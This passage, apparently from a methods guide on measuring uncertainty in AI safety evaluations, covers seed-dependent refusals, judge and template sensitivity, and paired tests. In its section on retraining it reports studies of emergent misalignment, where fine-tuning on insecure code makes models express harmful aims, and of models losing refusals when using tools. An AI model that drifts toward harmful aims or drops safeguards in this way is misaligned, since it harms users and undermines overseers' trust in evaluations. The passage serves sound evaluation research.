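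Averaging over several runs helps a comparison between models much more than it helps a single score, because similar models tend to find the same questions hard. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels most of the variation between questions, but the chance variation of both models adds up. All of Wang's tests score whether answers are correct, many of them in maths and code, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of test.

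For a single score on a safety test, the between-item part of the variance may well be larger than the within-item part. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, three times under each of four conditions. Depending on the condition and benchmark, the model changed its answer across the three runs on 6% to 21% of the questions, and any two runs disagreed on 4% to 14%. Halving the disagreement between two runs and dividing by the total variance gives a within-item share of at most 21% to 39%. The true share is somewhat lower because two different answers can both be wrong. For these questions, adding new ones would improve the score's precision more than running the same ones again.

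A tester who calculates the between-item part directly from a few runs per item will overestimate it, because the average of K runs still contains 1/K of the chance variation. The tester has to subtract that amount. In a check with five runs per question, Wang found that without this correction, estimates of the between-item part of a difference were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

#### Mixed models

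NIST estimates the split with generalized linear mixed models, which are common in medicine and psychology but rare in AI testing. The model treats the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) as the sum of the AI system's ability and the ease of the item, and assumes that ease follows a bell curve across items. The software finds the abilities and the width of the curve that best fit all the responses. The wider the curve, the more of the variation comes from differences between items rather than from chance on each item.

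One way to express the result is as the share of variance that lies between items, σ² / (σ² + π²/3). Here σ is the standard deviation of the bell curve, and π²/3, about 3.3, is the variance of a single response under the logistic model. If σ is 2, the share is 4 / 7.3, or 55%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this formula to comments from human and AI peer reviewers and finds that 25% to 29% of the variance lies between the papers under review. These shares are on the log-odds scale, so they are not directly comparable with shares of the plain variance of 0s and 1s.

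NIST fitted its statistical models to the answers of 22 language models. Its announcement of the work, *New Report*, compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. The language models averaged roughly 83% on both. On "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid, their scores varied less between questions, but their answers to each question were less consistent. The two tasks therefore differed in the same way as the blind-spot model and the erratic one, though less sharply.

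Mixed models also gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they require extra assumptions, including that the log-odds follow a bell curve. That assumption suits a test on which a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on most items, but it poorly describes a safety test on which a model never fails on most prompts and always fails on a few.

The output of mixed models is also easy to misread. Encarnación and colleagues fitted one to the SafetyBench questions and found an odds ratio of 0.53 for ChatGPT's web interface compared with the API, the channel through which programs call the model. This means that the odds of a correct answer were about half as high on the web interface, but they describe it as being about half as likely to answer correctly. If the API version answers a question correctly 95% of the time, its odds are 19 to 1. The web interface's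 odds would be about 10 to 1, or 91%. The overall gap in accuracy was only 2.6 percentage points.

### Refusals that change with the seed

Larsen provides the most direct evidence on harmful requests. The full experiment put the same 876 requests to Llama 3.1 8B and three other small open models. The requests came from the public collections AdvBench (491) and HarmBench (385) and had no added jailbreak text. Each model received each request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, and a Claude model gave each of the 70,080 responses one of three labels. The table gives the share of requests whose five responses at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

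| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, a model can respond differently to the same request. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals, and the order can depend on how many requests the machine is processing at once. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then changes too. All five responses were identical for 73% of the requests to Llama but only 18% of those to Qwen 2.5.

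Some of the changes came from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times, but the judge labelled those identical responses inconsistently for nine of the requests. The judge therefore caused at least nine of the model's 81 flips at temperature 0.

Many flips were between a refusal and a partial answer, which some testers would count as equally safe. Over all 20 runs, an average of 24.9% of requests had more than one label. Counting partial answers as refusals lowered Larsen's figure to 11.4%, and counting them as compliance lowered it to 17.8%.

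These flips hardly affect the average because the upward and downward changes mostly cancel. Even if a quarter of the 876 requests had an unsafe rate of one half and the rest never varied, the standard error from rerunning the whole test would be about 0.8 percentage points. A tester who compared only the aggregate scores would see almost the same number each time and could easily conclude that the model behaves consistently.

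Larsen recommends more runs per request at higher temperatures. For Llama at temperature 1, one run matched the majority label of the five seeds 90.3% of the time and three runs matched it 94.8% of the time, compared with 98.7% for a single run at temperature 0. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the runs being checked also help determine the majority. The majority is also an odd target for a safety test, since a request that produces harmful instructions in two of five runs is still labeled safe. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs 14 runs on an item that fails 20% of the time and 29 on one that fails 10%.

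### Agents and their computing environment

An agent takes many steps, and a small difference at any of them can change the outcome. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to 0 for the models that allowed it, so most of the variation in those models' results should come from rounding and server load. Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so their results may also vary because of ordinary sampling.

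The study scores each task's outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the task's runs that succeed, and averages the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four of the five agree, and 0.04 if only three do. The score equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so it falls as the within-item variance, p(1 − p), rises. With five runs, the measure slightly overstates consistency, because an agent with a one-half chance of success on each task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

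Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models and no reliable improvement in recent ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Another possible reason is that an agent that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent. Repeated runs of a task tended to include similar types of action in a different order, which makes it harder to predict when an agent will do something risky.

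Rounding and server load affect the score more or less at random, but other features of the environment push it in one direction. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, agents could install large software packages and use other approaches that had previously run out of memory. On SWE-bench, which needs fewer resources, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

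More runs under one limit would make the score for that limit more precise but would not reveal such an effect. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their configurations. These were tests of capability, but the same effect could occur in a safety test. An agent that crashes before it reaches the harmful step will usually count as safe, so tight limits could make a dangerous agent look safer than it is.

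The interface is part of the environment too. Encarnación and colleagues ran the same questions through the API and through ChatGPT's web interface, which adds its own instructions and moderation. Two answers to the same question disagreed 1.14 to 1.30 times as often when they came from different interfaces as when both came from whichever interface was less consistent. On SafetyBench, the API was more accurate without web search (88.5% against 85.9%), but the web interface was more accurate with it (84.4% against 80.6%). Refusals were rare and inconsistent. Only four questions ever drew one, and three of those did so in just one of three runs.

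### Training the model again

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much the training seed affects safety. They fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless sets of instructions, five times each with different seeds, and tested every version on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a version of Llama complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

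Part of that gap comes from sampling, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 requests and a rate near 78%, sampling alone gives each score a standard error of at most 2 points, so five scores would typically span at most about 4.6 points from lowest to highest. The seed probably accounts for much of the rest, but some of the gap is bound to be luck because it was chosen as the largest in the study.

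Only some of the study's conclusions held despite the variation. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful with every combination of model and data. A higher temperature also made the Llama versions more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one model might have concluded the opposite.

Seeds can also determine whether an effect seems to exist. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it express harmful aims on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested this in 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds. A judge scored three completions of each of 240 prompts for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much the insecure code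 lowered the score for the five models in which the drop was statistically significant with at least one seed.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant drop.)

A study with only seed 100 would have reported emergent misalignment in two of the 12 models, and a study with only seed 200 would have reported it in five. Schreiber and Goldstein count the two models with significant results on both seeds as consistent cases and the other three as partial. Because they print the numbers, readers can see that the results from the two seeds differ less than these labels suggest. All ten drops are positive, and the Llama results differ mainly in the size of the drop.

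The seed also affected the proposed remedy, which is to stop training before the misalignment appears. With one seed, the last safe point for Qwen3-235B was step 24 of 40, when the model had learned 97% of the task. With the other, it was step 12, when the model had learned 75%. A developer who took the stopping point from the first training run and applied it to the second would have trained the model 12 steps past its last safe point.

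#### Why more prompts cannot replace a second training run

A sampling seed affects one response at a time, so its effects average out over many prompts, but a training seed changes the model's parameters and so affects its responses to every prompt. If one training run produces a model that refuses slightly less readily, it will do so across much of the test, and adding prompts will only make the estimate for that model more precise. For clustered standard errors, all the responses from one trained model form a single cluster.

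Suppose the true unsafe rate is around 14% and varies between retraining runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The total standard deviation is then the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations from retraining and sampling.

| Independent prompts | Trained models | From prompts (points) | From training (points) | Combined standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
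| 200 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

With one trained model, the combined error is at least 3 points, however many prompts the tester uses. The tester would not know this, because the 3 points can't be estimated from one model, so a report based on 20,000 prompts would give a standard error of 0.2 points.

A tester can use the variation on each item to calculate how much the aggregate score would vary between reruns with different sampling seeds. This is far more precise than taking the standard deviation of a few total scores. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the estimate was about 500 times smaller. The method requires a separate random draw for every question, and Wang notes that training seeds do not meet this condition. Measuring their effect requires training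 several models.

The effect of changing the training seed varies from test to test. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found more significant differences than chance would produce on NQ, a question-answering test, but fewer than chance would produce on HellaSwag.

### Each seed, a range or a standard deviation

Training is expensive, so most studies use only a few seeds. With two to five seeds, it is usually best to show every result, as Schreiber and Goldstein do. This takes hardly any space and lets readers calculate whatever summary they prefer.

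A standard deviation from only a few seeds is less informative than it looks. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which compares ways of training a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, reports the mean and standard deviation of results from two seeds. With two results, the standard deviation is just their difference divided by √2. If results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.4 to 32 times the observed one. With five seeds it runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times, and with ten from 0.7 to 1.8 times.

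In the same study, the largest gap between the two seeds, across three training recipes and up to 12 rounds of training, was 2.3 points for unsafe responses to harmful requests and 8.0 points for refusals of harmless ones on a test called XSTest. These gaps are more useful than the standard deviations. They show that a claim about fewer needless refusals requires more seeds than a claim about harmful answers. However, each figure is the largest of about 35 comparisons, so it overstates the typical gap.

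A range from lowest to highest, which Fraser and colleagues draw as a band, suits charts with many conditions. It also shows the worst result, which matters if a developer might release any one of the trained models. But ranges grow with the number of seeds, so a study that trains more models will seem to have less stable results. The expected range is 1.1 standard deviations for two seeds, 2.3 for five and 3.1 for ten. Later results can also fall outside the range. If all seeds are equally likely to give the extreme result, a sixth model has a one-in-three chance of falling outside the range of the first five.

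With about ten or more seeds, the standard deviation is reasonably reliable and allows comparisons between studies of different sizes. The report should make clear whether a plus-or-minus figure is the standard deviation, which describes how far one more trained model is likely to be from the average, or the standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of seeds.

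Reporting only the average over seeds discards most of the information gained from the extra training runs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds unless it states otherwise, and reports the mean. The mean is more reliable than a single result, but a mean misalignment rate of 20% could come from seeds at 19%, 20% and 21% or from seeds at 2%, 8% and 50%.

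## How much does the result depend on the wording and the judge?

The tester chooses the template around each item and the judge that scores each response, and both stay the same when the test is rerun with new seeds or newly trained models. If either one raises or lowers the score, it does so in every rerun, so the tester can detect the effect only by changing that template or judge.

Suppose the invented team puts its 200 prompts into four more templates, before and after the safety training, and uses the same judge throughout.

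| Template | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 20% | 14% | −6 |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | −8 |
| 3 | 17% | 11% | −6 |
| 4 (asks the model to reason first) | 18% | 19% | +1 |
| 5 | 21% | 13% | −8 |

With five templates, the team can print every score. In a summary, it could give the median and range, which are 20% (17–23%) before training and 14% (11–19%) after. The two ranges overlap, but the model did better after training on four of the five templates. The team should report that count so readers can see whether the ranking of the two conditions holds when the wording changes. A developer who can't control how people phrase their requests also needs the worst template's score, which after training is 19%, five points above the original template's.

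### Chosen templates and sampled templates

A tester may choose templates because each one matters in itself, such as the system prompt of a real product or the format of a known jailbreak. The results then apply only to those templates. Alternatively, the tester can draw templates at random from a large pool of wordings for the same request. Those results can support a claim about other wordings, but only ones like those in the pool.

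If the team's five templates are a random sample, it can treat them as five observations. The mean change is −5.4 points and the standard deviation between templates is 3.7, so the standard error is 3.7 / √5, or 1.7. With five observations, the t multiplier is 2.78, so the 95% interval runs from −10.0 to −0.8. This is modest evidence that training helps on these 200 prompts under a typical wording. If the team picked the templates by hand, the interval has no clear meaning. This distinction is easy to miss. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompt families, one of which asks the model to reason step by step, as a sample from all commonly used strategies, though the three may not resemble the rest.

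The range from the lowest to the highest score grows with the number of templates, as it does with seeds, because an extra template can widen the range but never narrow it. If scores across templates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, a team using five templates would report a range of about 7 points, and a team using 100 would report about 15 for the same model. Reports should therefore give the number of templates beside the range. With many templates, the 5th and 95th percentiles are a better choice because the gap between them doesn't keep growing as templates are added.

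### A refusal test under four system prompts

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse requests for help with protein design. To test the effect of wording, they gave five models each of 36 requests five times under each of four system prompts. A third of the requests were about harmless human proteins and the rest were about proteins from dangerous organisms. The table gives the refusal rates.

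| Model | No system prompt | Researcher persona | User described as credentialed | Told to refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |

These are chosen templates, and a range would describe them badly. Nova Pro's range is 86.7 points, but all of it comes from an instruction to refuse. The model never refused under the other three prompts. The range measures how well Nova Pro follows a safety instruction, which is useful to know, but it is a poor measure of sensitivity to wording. The same instruction lifted Nova Pro from joint last to second place, above Claude Sonnet 4.6.

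Sonnet's range of 6.7 points looks small partly because the model refused every request about a dangerous organism under every system prompt. Its refusal rate on the harmless requests rose from 41.7% without a system prompt to 61.7% when the prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher, though one might expect that description to reduce refusals. The size of this increase is quite uncertain because there were only 12 harmless requests.

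### PromptEval

Researchers have studied this problem since at least 2023. Sclar and colleagues found that small formatting changes could shift some open models' accuracy by as much as 76 points, and they proposed reporting the spread between the best and worst format. Mizrahi and colleagues found that model rankings under different wordings often agreed only weakly, and they suggested comparing models by a summary of their scores over many templates, such as the average.

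Testing a model on 100 templates takes 100 times as many runs as testing it on one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that estimates the whole distribution of scores over a given pool of templates from a small fraction of those runs. PromptEval was built for tests that mark answers right or wrong, but the steps are the same when answers are marked safe or unsafe.

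Suppose the invented team combines its 200 prompts with 100 templates, which gives 20,000 possible runs, but can do only 800. PromptEval first chooses which 800 to run. It repeatedly picks a template with the fewest runs so far and pairs it with one of the least-used prompts not yet paired with it. Each template ends up with about eight prompts, and each prompt appears in about four templates.

The tester runs those 800 cells, scores each as 1 (unsafe) or 0 (safe), and fits a logistic model to the scores:

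P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the tendency of template i to draw out unsafe responses, and βⱼ is the resistance of prompt j. Fitting finds the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. Since each prompt appears in several templates, the method can separate a template's tendency from the resistance of the prompts it happened to get. Eight runs are still very few for estimating a template's θ, so the more accurate versions predict it from features of the template, such as its number of line breaks and colons or a numerical representation of its text.

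PromptEval then fills in the rest of the grid. Suppose one template had two unsafe responses in its eight runs, and the fitted probabilities for its 192 missing prompts add up to 30. Its estimated score is (2 + 30) / 200, or 16%, where the raw average would have been 25%. The last step is to sort the 100 estimates and read off the median and whatever other percentiles the tester wants. (These are percentiles over templates; percentiles over items answer a different question.)

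Raw averages would be too noisy for this purpose. At a true rate of 14%, eight runs give a standard error of 12 percentage points, so the 100 raw scores would vary widely even if every template had the same effect.

Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated percentiles over 100 templates on MMLU with only as many runs as two ordinary evaluations. The median took the fewest runs to estimate. The extremes took more, which is a drawback for safety testers because they care most about the worst templates. The logistic model also assumes that a template shifts the log-odds of every item by the same amount. A template that unlocks answers only about chemical weapons, for example, would violate that assumption, and the method could easily miss it.

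Their complete MMLU data show that an average can hide the effect of wording. Averaged over all 57 subjects, scores changed fairly little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best of 15 models with every template. But within a single subject, most models' scores varied by around 10 points.

### The multi-variant audit

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten small instruction-following models on five benchmarks, none about safety. They put the same 500 questions from each benchmark into five templates: a plain version, one with the instruction moved, one with three worked examples, one with no explicit instruction and one with a different output format. They left out the output-format template when calculating the range between the best and worst templates.

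On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the range was 2.8 points for Qwen-2.5-3B, 8.4 for Phi-4-mini and 50.0 for the larger Mistral-7B. Model size did not reliably predict the range on any of the five benchmarks. All ten models have fewer than 8 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the much larger models that most people use.

The format template revealed a fault in the scoring. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the template asked the model to reason step by step before answering, and the accuracy of the five main models fell from 71–90% to 10–20%, mostly below random guessing. The scoring program looked for the answer letter at the start of the response, where the models now wrote phrases such as "Let's look at...". When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same responses for a final answer instead, they recovered 94%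 of the lost accuracy on average.

The same fault may explain the largest range in the audit, 91.6 points on SST-2, for a DeepSeek model trained to reason before it answers. In a safety test, a program that looks for "I can't help" in the opening words of a response could fail the same way.

### One judge, identical responses

Larsen's judge sometimes gave identical responses different labels, and other judges do the same. In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane (2026) had a judge grade the same 100 replies from a Tamil chatbot four times, at temperature 0. It rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. Between the first two passes, 12 verdicts changed from usable to unusable and one changed the other way. Independent random changes would rarely be so lopsided, so something probably made the judge stricter throughout the second pass. Grading more replies would not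 have averaged that out. Kumaresan and colleagues now report the mean over several passes and show each pass.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to pick the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 pairs. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair disagreed with its majority verdict. This instability was concentrated in a few pairs. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight pairs. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use.

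Some judges look far steadier. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test with images and several turns of conversation, the judge scored identical outputs three times, and for most models the standard deviation of the average score was very small. However, individual verdicts can change while the average stays steady, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Repeated verdicts can also match only because a stored reply was reused. When Anand (2026) first repeated each judgment in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of the repeats were identical to the last byte because an intermediary service had stored the first reply and returned it again.

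### Different instructions and different judges

The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one Claude Sonnet judge scored six models under 12 versions of its instructions, in four groups of three. The versions within a group differed only in surface wording. Depending on the version, the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Averaged across the six models, the range was 13.4 percentage points over all 12 versions and 10.8 points within the most variable group. The second figure is about four-fifths of the first, almost exactly what one would expect if the groups made no difference. Rewording alone could therefore account for nearly all the variation.

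Maia Polo and colleagues also tried 100 wordings of the instructions for a judge of general answer quality. The ranking of four similar models changed under 36% of them.

A different judge can apply a different standard of safety. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the safety of responses. The judges agreed fairly closely on violence and other obvious harms. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most responses unsafe, reasoning that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges mostly did not. More runs can't settle that disagreement, so the tester has to decide which standard to apply.

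Consistency doesn't guarantee quality either. When GPT-4o-mini judged the regulated advice, which it had also written, its safety verdicts matched across all six languages 100% of the time, apparently because it gave every response the same verdict.

A strict judge's bias sometimes cancels out when testers compare results before and after an intervention, because the judge is equally strict both times. In the pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety test, switching to a judge from another company raised the overall unsafe rate from 6.4% to 17.4%. But in the main study, switching judges changed the differences between conditions by at most 1.1 points.

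### The clinical judge study

The bias did not cancel in a medical study from July 2026. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt that tells a model to list the evidence it has and what is missing, and to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if the information is insufficient. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 each answered 300 clinical questions twice, once with a standard prompt and once with the new one, for 1,200 pairs of responses. Many of the questions lacked details a doctor would need. A response counted as unsafe if it gave a definite answer anyway, without stating the uncertainty or asking for what was missing.

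The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, rated 49.3% of the standard responses unsafe and 24.7% of the others, a reduction of 24.7 points (95% interval 21.8 to 27.7). When Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same 1,200 pairs under the same rubric, the reduction was 13.1 points.

The wording of the new prompt mattered much less. On a smaller set of questions, the original prompt reduced the unsafe rate by 29.4 points according to the main judge, and two paraphrases reduced it by 29.4 and 28.1 points.

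Both judges scored 3,534 responses, including some from extra experiments. GPT-5.4-nano called 1,147 responses unsafe that Sonnet passed, while Sonnet called only 15 unsafe that GPT-5.4-nano passed. GPT-5.4-nano therefore flagged almost every response that Sonnet did, which suggests that it is simply the stricter judge. If each had flagged hundreds of responses that the other passed, they would have been measuring different things. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* applies the same check to its own two judges.

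Doctors who did not know the judges' verdicts then rated samples of the responses. Afrasyab excluded one doctor's ratings of the disputed cases as unreliable. The other two doctors agreed with Sonnet that the response was safe in all 46 disputed cases they could assess. In another sample, chosen to contain more unsafe responses, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six responses that most doctors considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones.

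A constant rate of false alarms would have made the reduction look smaller. If the main judge flagged 45% of safe responses under both prompts, a true fall from 13% unsafe to zero would have looked like a fall from 52% to 45%. The judge flagged only 24.7% of the responses to the new prompt, so its false-alarm rate must have been lower there than on the standard responses. In a sample that covered both prompts, the doctors considered only 6.7% of responses unsafe. Much of the 24.7-point reduction therefore probably came from the judge flagging fewer safe answers, though the doctors' samples are too small to estimate how much.

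The new prompt did change the models' behaviour. Afrasyab also tested prompts with the same section headings but different instructions, and the main judge's unsafe rate ranged from 23% to 80%, so the judge was not just rewarding the headings. But with the new prompt, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% on questions that contained enough information for a diagnosis.

The judges' disagreement also varied by model. GPT-5.4-nano gave Gemini 3.5 Flash an unsafe rate 54 points higher than Sonnet did, but its rate for Grok 4.3 was only 5 points higher. Comparing Gemini and Grok using the main judge alone would have greatly exaggerated the gap between them.

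### Why more items do not correct the judge

Anand's formula shows what such an interaction does to a comparison. With one verdict per judge on each response, the error variance of a model's score relative to other models is:

σ²(model × item) / n(items) + σ²(model × judge) / n(judges) + σ²(rest) / (n(items) × n(judges))

The middle term measures how much a judge favours particular models, apart from its general strictness, and adding items does not reduce it. Suppose this favouritism has a standard deviation of 2 points of unsafe rate. With one judge and unlimited items, the measured unsafe rates of two equally safe models could still differ by up to 1.96 × √(2 × 2²), or 5.5 points, in 95% of comparisons. Three judges would reduce that to 3.2 points. A model before and after safety training counts as two models here, so the invented team's six-point improvement would barely exceed the 5.5-point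 range for a single judge.

Anand estimated the terms from 350,000 judgments of general answer quality on a scale from 0 to 5. With one judge and unlimited items, the smallest detectable difference was between 0.40 and 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points, too small to detect in this setup. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, and the problem shrank considerably when only the six current models served as judges. It nearly disappeared when judges compared two responses directly, but then whichever response came first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

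### Templates and judges in one table

A judge may also fail on one template in particular. Weidener and colleagues used a different panel of three judges for the system-prompt experiment because their main judges were unavailable. One judge on this panel labelled 58% of the responses empty or unusable, including long technical answers, and failed most often on DeepSeek R1's longest reasoning. When such labels counted as refusals, R1's refusal rate was 93.3% without a system prompt and 77.2% when it was told to refuse in doubtful cases, so the instruction appeared to make it more willing to help. Without those labels, the rates were 15.0% and 31.1%.

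Testing every template with every judge can expose this kind of failure. To do this, the hypothetical team only needs to run a second judge on the responses it has already stored.

| Template | First judge: before → after | Second judge: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 20% → 14% (−6) | 13% → 9% (−4) |
| 2 | 23% → 15% (−8) | 14% → 9% (−5) |
| 3 | 17% → 11% (−6) | 11% → 8% (−3) |
| 4 (asks the model to reason first) | 18% → 19% (+1) | 12% → 8% (−4) |
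| 5 | 21% → 13% (−8) | 13% → 8% (−5) |
| Median change | −6 | −4 |

The second judge flags fewer responses than the first under every template, and its results show a smaller improvement from training, but they show one under all five templates. If the team had tried the second judge only on the original template, it would have concluded that training fails when the model reasons first. The full table suggests another possible explanation, that the first judge flags the trained model's reasoning about a harmful request as if it were help with the request. The second judge might equally be missing real harm. After training, the first judge flagged 38 responses under template 4 and the second flagged 16, so they disagree on at least 22, few enough for someone on the team to read.

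## Did the intervention help, prompt by prompt?

The invented team tested the same 200 prompts before and after its safety training, so it can calculate a paired difference for each prompt. With unsafe responses scored 1 and safe ones 0, each difference is −1, 0 or 1.

| Before → after | Prompts | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → safe | 26 | −1 |
| Safe → unsafe | 14 | +1 |
| Unsafe both times | 14 | 0 |
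| Safe both times | 146 | 0 |

The mean difference is (14 − 26) / 200, or −6 points. This is the net change, while the flip rate is 20%.

### The standard error of a change

If the team had used different prompts in each round, the two averages would be independent and their variances would add. The ordinary standard errors are 2.8 points before training and 2.5 after, so the standard error of the change would be √(2.8² + 2.5²), or 3.7 points. The 95% interval would run from −13.3 to +1.3.

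For tests that share their items, Miller applies the ordinary standard-error formula to the item-by-item differences. The squared differences average 40 / 200 = 0.20. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.0036, leaves a variance of 0.196. The paired standard error is √(0.196 / 200), or 3.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −12.1 to +0.1 points. The team has some evidence that training helped, but the interval just includes zero.

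Each flip, in either direction, adds 1 to the sum of squared differences, so when the net change is small, the paired standard error is close to √(flip rate / number of prompts). For a given number of prompts, a fall from 20% to 14% is stronger evidence if fewer of them flipped.

| Unsafe → safe | Safe → unsafe | Flip rate | Paired SE (points) | 95% interval | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
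| 12 | 0 | 6% | 1.7 | −9.3 to −2.7 | 0.0005 |
| 26 | 14 | 20% | 3.1 | −12.1 to +0.1 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 28 | 34% | 4.1 | −14.0 to +2.0 | 0.18 |

### McNemar's test

The last column comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts that flipped. If training had no effect on the average, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, and the split would behave like 40 tosses of a fair coin. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a study of financial question answering, gives the exact formula, in which the p-value is twice the probability of getting the smaller count or fewer. The chance of 14 or fewer heads in 40 tosses is 4.0%, so the p-value is 0.08.

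A common approximation divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum. Here that gives (26 − 14)² / 40 = 3.6, just short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The exact test is more reliable when few prompts flip.

The 160 unchanged prompts do not affect the p-value. A split of 26 to 14 would also give a p-value of 0.08 in a test of 2,000 prompts, where the net change would be only 0.6 percentage points. A report should therefore always give the size of the change alongside the p-value.

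A pair can also be two versions of a prompt instead of two rounds of the same one. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) gives each model 300 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the victim is the user's intimate partner, and uses McNemar's test to check whether that difference changes how often the model refuses.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compares refusals with and without tools for seven models that accept images and text. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped refusing 228 requests when it used tools and started refusing 96 others, so the net loss of 132 refusals came from 324 changed outcomes. Every model lost more refusals than it gained on all three benchmarks. The narrowest split, 236 to 192 for Kimi-K2.5, has a p-value of 0.038, which would not be significant after a correction for 21 tests, so the consistent direction is more convincing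 than that result alone.

### Adding the clusters

The standard error of 3.1 points and the p-value of 0.08 were calculated as if the 200 prompts were independent, but the prompts are 40 scenarios in five wordings each. Miller's clustered formula applies to differences as well as scores. If the differences within a scenario have a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, and the standard error rises from 3.1 to 4.4 points. The interval then runs from −14.7 to +2.7, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

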